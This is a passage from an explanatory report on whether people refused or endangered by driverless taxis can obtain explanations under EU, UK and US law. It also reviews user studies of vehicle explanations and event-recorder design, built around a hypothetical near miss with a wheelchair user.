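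The right to an explanation requires personal data, a decision, no real human involvement and a significant effect. A taxi passenger with a customer account easily meets the first condition, but the other three are harder to meet.

When a lender relies on a credit score, it can be unclear who made the decision. The lender can say that it only followed the score, and the agency that produced the score can say that it decided nothing. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

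The condition about human involvement is a weakness in the law, because Article 22 may not apply when a bank employee genuinely reviews a computer's recommendation and then accepts it. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones, since people may follow a computer's advice because it seems infallible or to limit their own responsibility.

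Under the same condition, replacing taxi drivers with software could give refused passengers a right to an explanation that they did not have before. When a human driver turns away a passenger with a guide dog, there is no automated decision to explain, but there is one if a driverless fleet's booking software rejects that passenger.

The hardest question for transport is probably whether a decision's effect is significant. One missed ride may not qualify, although a missed ride to hospital might. The test also applies to one decision at a time, so it can miss a harmful pattern. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of automated pricing that consistently charges certain groups more. A passenger overcharged 40 cents on each of 300 trips might never have a single decision worth contesting.

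### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what a controller must explain began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was hard to understand.

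CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute reached a federal court. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision, or even an adequate reason why it couldn't.

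CK won her case but still did not get an explanation. She had to ask the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which was unsure what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice. That court referred its questions to the EU Court of Justice in February 2022 and received an answer on February 27, 2025.

The Court held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. CK had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used, and how. The word "actually" matters because she could not learn from a general leaflet on credit scoring how the company had reached its result about her.

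Giving the customer the algorithm would not have been enough either, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, says that a full description of every step would also be insufficient. The customer needs an explanation that lets her check whether the data are accurate and whether the company used them lawfully.

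Suppose a scoring formula has 200 terms, one of which lowers the score of people who move often, and the agency has recorded one of a customer's moves three times. She could read the whole formula without noticing the mistake. If the agency told her that four recent changes of address had lowered her score, she would know that two of them were wrong. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which would be a counterfactual explanation.

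Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*. The Court ruled that a controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or somebody else's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically bar access that would compromise a trade secret.

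This arrangement is good for someone like the woman at the crossing, if she can use it at all. A taxi operator may have real secrets in its detection software, such as how confident the system must be before it brakes, but it would have to show them to an independent body instead of deciding for itself that they were too sensitive to discuss.

The case also shows how weak a right can be in practice. The dispute was over a €10 contract, and the EU court took three years just to answer the questions referred to it. That court does not decide the underlying dispute, so the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would persist for that long. But the small sum did not defeat CK's claim, which should help anyone whose operator argues that a taxi ride is too trivial to explain.

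Article 22 of the GDPR may soon change. A proposal from November 2025 would clarify that a company may rely on the article's exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, but it would not remove the duty to explain them. The separate amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in July 2026 do not change Article 22.

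The same proposal would let controllers reject access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. An operator might try to use this provision to refuse a request from a pedestrian who wants footage mainly to complain about the driving.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. They can obtain from the operator "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", along with the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The full text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu, under *Article 86*.

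Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated. A job applicant could use it even if a recruiter read the software's ranking and made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is mainly useful for decisions in which a human took part.

The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. It excludes point 2 of that list, which, according to the wording on Springlex, covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies such as water and electricity.

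The term "road traffic" probably doesn't cover driverless taxis. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, an official page of examples, applies it to systems that adjust traffic lights, detect heavy objects on weak bridges or control traffic at junctions. None of the examples is a vehicle's own driving system.

A traffic control system raises a question of fairness because it can give some road users priority over others. If it kept pedestrians waiting longer so that cars could pass, Article 86 would not entitle the pedestrians to an explanation.

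Leaving point 2 aside does not help the woman at the crossing, because driving software does not appear elsewhere in Annex III. It comes under a different part of the Act, which covers AI in products that already have safety laws. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because unexpected steering could cause a collision. Software that does all the driving must surely count too.

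But vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, and almost none of the Act's usual rules for high-risk systems apply to products in that section. Under Article 2(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply. The EU intends to build the technical requirements into its vehicle laws instead. Those laws determine whether a vehicle model may go on sale, and give pedestrians no right to an explanation.

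Annex III can still cover a taxi company's other software. If a program screened out an applicant for a remote assistant job, the applicant could ask for an explanation under Article 86. Annex III does not list the programs that book rides or decide whether to yield.

### Has Article 86 taken effect?

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but it is unclear whether they also postponed Article 86. The amended Article 113 moves the starting date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on the plain wording it has applied since the Act's general starting date, which is still August 2, 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that obligations the amendments do not address keep their old dates.

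One argument an operator could make for waiting is that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, one of the postponed parts, so perhaps no system has that status in law yet. This argument is not conclusive, because Article 86 defines the systems it covers by reference to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The stronger argument comes from Article 111(2), which covers older systems. Under that provision, "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date in December 2027 only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every Annex III system in use today is already on the market, and no change can count until then, so the provision, read literally, suspends Article 86 for all of them. A system whose design never changes significantly could stay exempt after that, although systems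 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The preamble supports a narrower reading, because it presents Article 111(2) as a grace period that lets companies keep selling an existing model without new certification. That has little to do with whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 describe only the "corresponding obligations" for high-risk systems as postponed and do not mention Article 86. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

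Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but the operator will probably object if anyone relies on it before December 2027. For fully automated decisions, the GDPR is safer to rely on.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's rights of access after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make significant decisions automatically in more situations than before. Its main provisions on this took effect in February 2026. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, which would cover a disability recorded in a passenger's account.

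In return, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement", so they should still apply if an employee approves every refusal without looking at it. The Act also requires organisations to handle complaints about their use of personal data and to acknowledge each one within 30 days.

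The British rules state the duty to inform people about a decision more directly than the GDPR does, but they still require a decision, personal data and a significant effect, conditions that are difficult for pedestrians to meet. British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, but its rules on credit are older than the GDPR and in some ways better. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is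 not enough.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company turns someone down because of a credit report. The company must identify the agency that supplied the report, and the person can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the company used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

These laws avoid two of the problems that CK faced. The applicant receives the notice without having to suspect anything or know her rights. She also receives it whether a person, a computer or both made the decision, so nobody has to argue over how much the bank employee contributed. The laws' weakness is that they cover only credit and, under the second law, certain other decisions based on background reports. They do not cover the ordinary refusal of a ride.

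New regulations under California's privacy law extend beyond credit. They require companies to give people access to information about automated decisions, including each decision's purpose, logic and outcome for them. Companies that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but they do not cover transport. Companies may also withhold trade secrets without first showing them to a court, a step the EU ruling requires.

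Californians can ask many larger companies for the personal information those companies hold about them. A passenger could get their booking history this way, and a pedestrian could perhaps get their image, but the company does not have to give reasons for its decisions.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. In its original form, the law would have entitled anyone who received an adverse decision to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. It covered areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and healthcare, but again not taxi rides. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026 and debated replacing it, so the 2024 text shows the approach but may not match the rights Coloradans have today.

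### A refusal, a near miss and a recording

Suppose the booking software of a driverless taxi service in an EU city blocks a passenger's account after she registers a wheelchair. She has a fairly good claim under the GDPR, because the software used her personal data to make a decision about her without human help, and losing access to the service is more serious than losing one ride. The operator would have to tell her which data led to the block and how. If the app only showed "no cars available" one evening, she could still ask for her booking records but would find it harder to demand an explanation.

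The effect on the woman at the crossing could have been very serious, but she was not injured, and a court might consider a fright too slight an effect. It is also not obvious that the taxi made a decision about her, especially if it never detected her. Any claim to an explanation under Article 22 would be a test case.

Her right to a copy of her data is more promising, because it does not depend on a decision or a significant effect. The camera may have recorded her even if the software failed to recognise her as a person. She would have to help the operator find her, since the GDPR does not require a company to identify everyone in its footage. The date, time, place and a description of her wheelchair might be enough.

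She should also ask for whatever the system recorded about her. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By analogy, the label the taxi gave her and the path it predicted for her may be her personal data too, though no court seems to have decided this for a vehicle. If the records showed that the software had classed her as a pedestrian who would wait at the kerb, she would have much of her explanation without relying on Article 22.

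She would need to act fast, because an operator may delete footage within days. Article 18 of the GDPR helps a little, because it lets her require the operator to keep a recording that it no longer needs but she needs for a legal claim. In the UK, it is a crime to destroy personal data to avoid disclosing it to someone who has asked for it.

A man the taxi filmed as he walked along the pavement has nearly the same right to a copy as the woman, because the right covers personal data whether or not the person was in danger. He is also entitled to be told about the filming, perhaps through a sign on the car and a fuller notice online, but the operator has no decision to explain to him.

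Being filmed does not bring him under the AI Act's rules on remote biometric identification either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that a system falls into this category only if it compares people's biometric data with a reference database to identify them. A taxi that merely locates a pedestrian does not do this. If the operator checked its footage against a database of faces, the system would be high-risk, but Article 86 would still apply only if there were a decision about him.

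The table shows what each of the three could claim.

| Legal right | Refused passenger | Pedestrian not yielded to | Pedestrian merely filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of personal data (EU and UK) | Yes, including booking records | Probably, if the footage survives and she can be found in it | The same |
| Explanation of an automated decision (EU and UK) | Arguable for a blocked account, weak for one missed ride | Doubtful | No |
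| Article 86 of the AI Act | No, unless a listed system such as a credit check caused the refusal | No | No |
| US federal credit notices | No, unless credit or a background report was involved | No | No |
| Copy of personal information (California residents) | Yes, from companies the law covers | Possibly | Possibly |
| California's rules on automated decisions, and Colorado's 2024 text | No | No | No |

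Some people have even weaker rights to an explanation. A man whose power wheelchair fits none of the operator's cars cannot get an explanation of an automated decision if managers chose the fleet without using his data. He would have to rely on disability law instead. Someone living outside the service area might learn that the app rejected her address because it was beyond the boundary, but the GDPR would not clearly entitle her to know why the company drew the boundary there.

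The woman at the crossing also cannot use her right of access to find out how often the taxis miss other wheelchair users, because it covers only her own data. The July 2026 amendments allow companies to process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but they do not oblige anyone to look for bias (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The permission is also not among the few provisions that apply to high-risk systems in vehicles, so the developer of a taxi's driving software apparently cannot rely on it.

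## What should an account say, and does it help the person who receives it?

Even if the operator agrees to answer the woman at the crossing, whether or not the law requires it to, it could still send her a polite letter that explains nothing. A useful account has to answer the question she asked, and cover the company's preparations as well as the few seconds at the crossing. Researchers have tested explanations on several hundred people playing passengers, but hardly ever on people outside the car.

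### Four kinds of question

In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues sort the questions people might ask a driverless vehicle into "what", "why", "why not" and "what if". Answering a "what" question requires only a description, while answering the others requires giving causes.

| Question | At the crossing | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|
| What? | What did the taxi do? | The action, with its time and place |
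| Why? | Why did it drive on? | The facts and the rule that led to the action |
| Why not? | Why did it not stop for me? | What ruled out the expected action, and whether that was a good reason |
| What if? | Would it have stopped if I had been standing? | The fact that changes, the facts that stay the same, and the result |

An operator can answer a "why" question truthfully without helping the person who asked, for example by saying that the taxi's route lay straight ahead and its lane was clear. A "why not" question is harder to evade because the operator has to compare what the taxi did with what the person expected. Researchers had neglected "why not" questions; only two of the 20 works that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated in their survey covered them, and both were by members of the survey team.

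Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people short driving videos and let them question the car, while a researcher secretly typed the answers. They asked over 300 questions and seldom used the words "why not" or "what if", but 18.5% of the questions challenged the car's decisions. One person asked what had taken it so long to stop, which implicitly asks why it did not stop sooner. People also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one, so an account needs to come with someone who can answer them.

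### What the account has to cover

An outcome-based account should cover perception, decision and action in that order, much as a good driver would. Omeiza and colleagues recorded a driving instructor in London talking as he drove, and analysed three hours of his commentary. He usually began by saying what kind of road user he saw, what it was doing and where it was. Then he announced his plan, sometimes with the relevant road rule. When there was a lot to observe, he picked out what mattered most.

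The instructor was explaining driving that went well. After a failure, the operator also has to say what the taxi should have done and at which step it went wrong.

The process-based part should start with fairness testing. The woman needs to know whether the company tested the taxi with wheelchair users at crossings, how many times, how the results compared with those for people on foot, and what the company did about any difference. A general statement such as "We test our vehicles extensively" doesn't give her these details. If the company ran no such test, it should tell her so.

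She also needs to know who is accountable for the event and, if another company developed the software, which company has to correct it.

Finally, the account should tell her how to get a human review, how long it will take and whether the reviewer can change the findings. The contact method has to be one she can use. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that people with visual, hearing, speech or mobility impairments may need different interfaces, such as braille, and the same surely applies to a complaints process.

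### The crossing, second by second

Suppose the taxi was travelling at 9 metres a second, or about 20 miles an hour, and needed about 14 metres to stop with moderate braking. Its software stops for a pedestrian if it estimates a more than 20% chance that they will cross. The event recorder shows the following.

| Time before reaching the crossing | Perception | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
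| 3 seconds (27 metres) | Pedestrian at the start of the crossing, wheelchair not recognised | 12% chance that she will cross, so drive on | No braking |
| 2 seconds (18 metres) | Pedestrian moving slowly towards the taxi's lane | 17% chance, so drive on | No braking |
| 1 second (9 metres) | Pedestrian has stopped | 3% chance, so drive on | No braking |

The taxi detected her while it still had room to stop, so the main failure was in its decision. The perception system contributed to that failure by missing the wheelchair. The brakes were not at fault because they received no command.

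The last row could mislead anyone who reads it alone. The software predicted that she would wait, and she did, but only because the taxi was not stopping. A developer who judged predictions by what happened next would count this one as a success.

### Would it have stopped for a standing adult?

This "what if" question is the most directly relevant to discrimination. To answer it, the operator can replay the event with only the woman replaced by an adult on foot. The position, direction, speed, light and traffic must stay the same, because a difference in one of them could affect the answer. Omeiza and colleagues' commentary project included a method for generating counterfactual explanations while holding chosen facts fixed.

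To make the change, the operator could edit the software's description of the scene so that the planner receives "adult on foot", which tests only the decision. It could instead replace the woman's figure in the sensor data, which also tests perception, but the result then depends on how realistic the substitute is.

One replay is not enough, because a tiny difference can push a prediction across the 20% threshold. Suppose the operator runs 100 replays for each type of pedestrian, varying position and speed slightly, and the taxi stops 94 times for the standing adult and 23 times for the wheelchair user. That would be strong evidence that the wheelchair made the difference here, but it would not show how often this happens across the city or whether it is unlawful.

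If the taxi had failed to stop for the standing adult just as often, the operator would still owe the woman an explanation, but her complaint would be about dangerous driving rather than unequal treatment.

When an account explains an outcome by describing what would have prevented it, the operator should not be the only one to choose which fact to change. The statement "If you had waited at the kerb, the taxi would have passed safely" is true, but it makes the failure sound like the pedestrian's mistake.

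### Three accounts of the same event

The passenger wants to know immediately what happened and whether to stay in the car. A short message could appear on the screen and play aloud:

> The taxi detected a person at the crossing and drove on because it predicted that they would wait. It did not touch them. We have saved the recording, and our staff will check whether the taxi should have stopped. You can press Help to speak to someone or end your ride.

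This leaves out any judgement of fault, because software that has just made a mistake usually cannot detect it. It also leaves out the percentages, which would take too long to explain, and anything about the woman herself. The replays have not happened yet. Once staff have reviewed the event, the passenger should get a second message with their conclusion.

The woman has more time and more at stake. Her account could read:

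> On 3 March at 5.42 pm, one of our taxis drove across the Mill Street crossing after you had started to cross. It should have stopped for you, and we are sorry that it did not. The taxi detected you three seconds before it reached the crossing, early enough to stop, but it did not recognise your wheelchair and wrongly predicted that you would wait. We replayed the event 100 times with a standing adult in your place, and the taxi stopped 94 times. With a wheelchair user, it stopped 23 times. We had tested the taxis with wheelchair users only in simulation. Two people had already complained about similar events, and we did not check the recordings. Until the developer corrects the software, our taxis will stop whenever anyone is at the edge of a marked crossing. We are responsible for what happened, including the software's mistake. If you disagree with any of this, our independent reviewer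 can look at the evidence again and change our findings within 14 days. You can reach her by phone, text or email, using the details below. You can also complain to the city's licensing authority. We have kept the recording, and you can ask for the part that shows you.

The letter omits the passenger's trip and other people's faces to protect their privacy. It also omits the raw sensor data and the 20% rule, which she could ask for but does not need to understand or challenge the finding. The earlier complaints embarrass the operator, but they belong in the letter because they show her that this was not a fluke.

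An investigator needs enough to reach a different conclusion from the operator's:

> On 3 March at 17:42, a driverless taxi failed to yield to a pedestrian at a marked crossing on Mill Street. It did not hit her. The second-by-second record shows that the vehicle could have stopped when it first detected her, but software version 8.2 never put the chance that she would cross above 17%. The brakes were working and received no command. The probable cause is that the software seems to rely on leg movement to predict whether someone will cross. We infer this from the replays and have not confirmed it. The developer ran 40 simulated encounters with wheelchair users and none on a test track. Our safety director approved the release on 12 January. We closed two similar complaints without checking the recordings. We attach sensor data from 30 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after it, the plans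 the software rejected and the risk it assigned to each, replay settings and results, test reports, complaint files and approval records.

This version leaves out the passenger's name and the rest of the trip, which are irrelevant to the failure. It separates the recorded facts from the operator's theory, so the investigator can accept the facts without accepting the theory.

### Which explanations do people understand?

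*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 101 people were divided into four groups. Everyone looked at still images of the same driving scenes and imagined riding in the car, but each group read captions that answered only one kind of question. Participants then took a 30-question quiz on similar scenes without captions and rated the explanations they had read.

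| Captions | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

People rated "why" explanations highest but answered questions best after reading "why not" explanations. The "why not" group's overall lead over the "why" group was not statistically significant, but on the ten questions about who had broken the road rules, the "why not" group clearly outscored every other group, which is encouraging for anyone who has to decide whether a taxi was at fault.

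The advantage of the "why not" captions may not come from the contrast alone. Omeiza wrote the captions from a template, and for near misses and collisions the "why not" captions stated the road rule emphatically, while the "why" captions said how somebody had broken it. The low score for "what if" captions is also weak evidence against the standing-adult question, because those captions only predicted the outcome of an action the car might take and did not change any fact about the people around it.

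In the near misses, someone else broke the rules and the car adjusted, which is the reverse of what happened at the crossing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people would respond to a car that explained its own mistake.

In a second study by Molaei and colleagues, 83 people watched videos of crashes and near-crashes. Some received a written explanation, some could question a chatbot, some had both and some had neither. On a quiz about the events, the median score was 65 for people who received the written explanation, whether or not they also had the chatbot. It was 58 for those with only the chatbot and 57 for those with neither, and the difference between those last two scores was not significant.

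People with only the chatbot often didn't ask what they needed to know, and 42% of their questions were about the event they had watched. The written explanations also had an advantage on the quiz, because both drew on the same expert notes. Still, the result suggests that an operator should give the woman a full account first and then take questions, rather than expect her to get the facts by questioning a chatbot.

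The chatbot's answers about the events were 95% accurate, but its answers to more general questions were right only about half the time. It ran on GPT-3, so a current model would probably do much better. The videos actually showed human drivers, and the chatbot's answers presented notes on their behaviour as an account of what a machine did. This shows how easily an explanation can sound right without coming from the vehicle.

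### When detail makes people anxious

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) gave 39 people three simulated rides in virtual reality, each about four minutes long. On one ride the spoken explanations were vague, calling every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign". The explanations on the other two rides were specific, but 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. A wrong explanation might call a pedestrian a cyclist, but the car always drove correctly.

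On a seven-point scale, average anxiety was 2.81 on rides with vague explanations, 2.79 with specific explanations that were nearly always right, and 3.93 with specific explanations that were wrong half the time. Perceived safety was 4.93 when the specific explanations were nearly always right and 3.86 when half were wrong. Specific explanations raised anxiety only when they revealed frequent errors.

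Vague explanations were no more reassuring than accurate, specific ones. The abstract of the preprint *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) says that hiding errors made people feel less safe, but the average ratings, 4.89 and 4.93, did not differ significantly. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), apparently an earlier report on the same experiment, also found neither style better for safety or anxiety, though specific explanations made more people think about taking over.

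Vague wording may instead have led to misplaced trust. One participant said that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better because its descriptions were correct, but the wording was too broad to be wrong. If the taxi described the woman only as a "road user", the passenger might feel calmer, but nobody could tell whether it had recognised her wheelchair.

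All three rides included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have felt better or worse with none.

### When explanations change little

Some explanations fail because they repeat the system's mistake. In *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, Schneider (2025) showed 113 people an online video of a ride in which the car made three harmless errors. It waited for a pedestrian who did not want to cross, queued behind parked cars and obeyed a stop sign on an advertising poster. Everyone received brief messages from the car, and 69 of them could also ask for more information.

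Passengers who could ask for more information did so more often after errors (95 of 207 opportunities) than after normal driving (53 of 207). The extra information increased their feeling of control but did not improve their experience of the ride or reduce their wish to take over. They expressed that wish after about 71% of errors, compared with 73% in the group that could not ask for more.

The reason is clear from the messages. Someone who asked why the car had stopped behind the parked cars was told that its sensors had detected the end of a traffic jam. The message accurately reported what the software had concluded, which confirmed that the car had not detected its mistake. Schneider calls this an information dilemma and suggests letting passengers contact a human operator. The experiment did not test that remedy, but a person could at least admit the mistake. A burst of requests for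 information could also alert the operator to an error the car had missed.

Explanations did improve the experience in Schneider's earlier experiments, where the car drove normally. In one, Schneider, Ghellal and colleagues (2021) gave 22 people virtual-reality shuttle rides with different kinds of feedback. Coloured light and a display of the surroundings made the ride more pleasant than no feedback. But according to Schneider's later thesis, none of the five kinds of feedback significantly improved people's understanding of the car, and vibration made it worse.

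### Hardly anyone has asked bystanders

Nearly all the participants in these experiments imagined themselves inside the car, and they were unrepresentative of the people most likely to need an account. Omeiza's 101 participants had no language or reading disorders, and all but six held a driving licence. Most of Schneider's participants were students.

Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) reviewed the field in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* and concluded that it remains unclear how existing methods will meet the needs of pedestrians and cyclists as well as drivers and passengers.

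Some research covers people outside the car, but it deals with signals during an encounter, such as a display that shows pedestrians the car is yielding. Omeiza's literature review describes a handful of studies with pedestrians, one with cyclists and one on pedestrians with reduced mobility. In the last of these, by Asha and colleagues in 2020, visual cues were the most important, and the best place for them was on the street rather than on the car. In another study, by Faas and colleagues in 2021, displays increased pedestrians' trust, but a display that showed only the car's status could lead them to trust the car too much.

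None of these studies gave a bystander an account after something had gone wrong. In one near-crash from the driving records that Molaei and colleagues used, a car turned across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian backed away, tripped and fell. Molaei's participants watched scenes like this from the passenger's seat, and after crashes and near-crashes some asked whether anyone was hurt. Nobody asked the pedestrian what they wanted to know.

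### Is trust the right measure?

Much of this research treats greater trust as a sign that an explanation has worked. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured confidence, comfort and trust among 206 people who were given different amounts of information. *When2Talk* (2026), which studies when a car should speak to its passengers, included an item on whether the car's messages helped people understand an event, but several on trust and reliability.

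People expect explanations to increase their trust, but when Omeiza gave people explanations, their trust mostly fell slightly. The change in their trust did not correlate with how well they understood the driving. In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 believed their trust would improve significantly if the car gave explanations. In interviews for *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), many of the 41 participants thought explanations would make them more comfortable.

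Trust is a poor test of an account given in response to a complaint, because an account can raise trust without being informative. The *Transparency Paradox* preprint cites research in which placebo explanations had similar positive effects to real ones. A company that wants people to ride in its cars has good reason to care about trust, but if it chose its wording by how much passengers trusted the car afterwards, it might well end up with vague terms such as "road user" and "traffic sign".

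A more useful experiment would give wheelchair users accounts of near misses and ask them which step had failed, whether the account contained a mistake the researchers had planted, and how they would challenge it. It could also check whether they made better decisions at the next crossing. If the operator has not yet corrected the software, a good account should make the woman trust its taxis less, and she would be right to wait until one has stopped before crossing.

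## How can a deployed system record events and answer requests?

The operator could write its letter to the woman at the crossing only because the taxi had kept a second-by-second record. The operator also needed software to replay the event, staff to interpret the results and a way for her to complain. Prototypes exist for most of the technical parts. Much less work has gone into ways to complain, especially for someone without an app or account.

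### A recorder and an explainer

In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues propose a design in which perception, planning and control each send data to an event recorder and to an "explainer", which turns the data into statements people can understand. The recorder can also send stored data to the explainer, so the explainer can work from live or past data.

A passenger could ask the explainer one question at a time, such as why the taxi has stopped. An accident investigator could export a log of explanations for a chosen period, such as 5.40 to 5.45 pm. Neither arrangement suits the woman well, because the taxi has gone by the time she thinks of a question, and five minutes of log would contain a lot of information about other people. An employee would have to export the log and answer her from it.

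The screens in automated vehicles offer less than this. Omeiza noted in 2022 that some show what the vehicle has detected and the path it plans to take, but passengers cannot use them to get answers to "why", "why not" or "what if" questions. The passenger could have learned from such a screen that the taxi had detected the woman, but not why it drove on.

### What the log has to contain

A recorder that stored only speed and braking would show that the taxi went over the crossing at a steady 9 metres a second. To explain why, the operator needs to know what the software detected and predicted. Omeiza and colleagues want vehicles to record how confident the software was in each detection, which plans it considered, the risk it assigned to each and the threshold it used to choose. The table lists what an operator would need to answer other complaints that involve no crash.

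| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time, position, and software and map versions | 17:42, Mill Street, version 8.2 | Which taxi it was, and whether a later update fixed the fault |
| Each detection, with its type, position and confidence | Pedestrian, 27 metres ahead, 91% | Whether the taxi detected the person, and as what |
| Predictions | 12% chance that she will cross | Whether the software misjudged her |
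| Plans considered, their risks and the threshold | Drive on or brake; brake above 20% | Why the taxi did not do what she expected |
| Traffic rule applied | Give way at a marked crossing | Whether the software took the rule into account |
| Commands and actual movement | No braking command, steady speed | Whether the brakes worked |
| Input from remote staff | None | Whether a person contributed to the decision |
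| Booking decisions | Cars available, reason for refusal, wait and fare quoted | Why a ride was late, expensive or unavailable |

The booking data has to come from a separate log, because a refused ride involves no vehicle. That log should include failed requests and passengers who gave up, as well as completed trips.

Traffic rules can be hard to record because driving software may not contain them in any readable form. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) wrote some of the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions in a restricted kind of English that a computer can convert into logic. A simulated car checks whether these rules permit it to enter a junction before it does so. The program can log each step of the reasoning and translate it into ordinary sentences.

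So far this works only in simulation, and Sartor and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct. If the perception system placed a pedestrian on the pavement when she was already on the crossing, the log would show valid reasoning from a false premise. Instructions such as "take extra care" are also hard to express as logic.

### Which moments to save

A taxi's sensors collect far more data than it can store indefinitely, so recorders usually overwrite old data unless something triggers a save. Omeiza and colleagues describe a more selective design called the Smart Black Box, which scores short stretches of data by their value and their similarity to one another. It stores the valuable ones at higher quality and discards the least valuable.

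This saves space, but what the system keeps depends on what its designers count as valuable. At Mill Street the taxi never braked, and it last estimated a 3% chance that the woman would cross, so the software's own measurements showed almost nothing unusual.

An operator could reasonably save the data whenever one of these events occurs:

- The car brakes hard, swerves or becomes immobilised.
- A pedestrian or cyclist comes within about two seconds of the car's path, even if the car does not brake.
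- The car drives over a marked crossing with somebody on it.
- The car first detects a person when it is already too close to stop.
- Two sensors disagree about whether anyone is there.
- Remote staff intervene, or a passenger asks for help or ends the ride early.
- The booking software refuses or cancels a ride, or a passenger gives up waiting.
- Anyone complains, by any route.

Several of these triggers fail if the car never detects the person. The operator could partly make up for this by saving random samples, or by running a slower, more accurate detector over recordings before deleting them.

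Passengers can report some of what the software misses, but the cars often drive without any. Abdelhalim (2026) found in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* that Waymo's cars had a passenger on board for about 54% of the 86 million miles they drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025. On the other roughly 40 million miles, a pedestrian might be the only human witness to a near miss.

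### What the recording standards cover

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires vehicles to store safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight.

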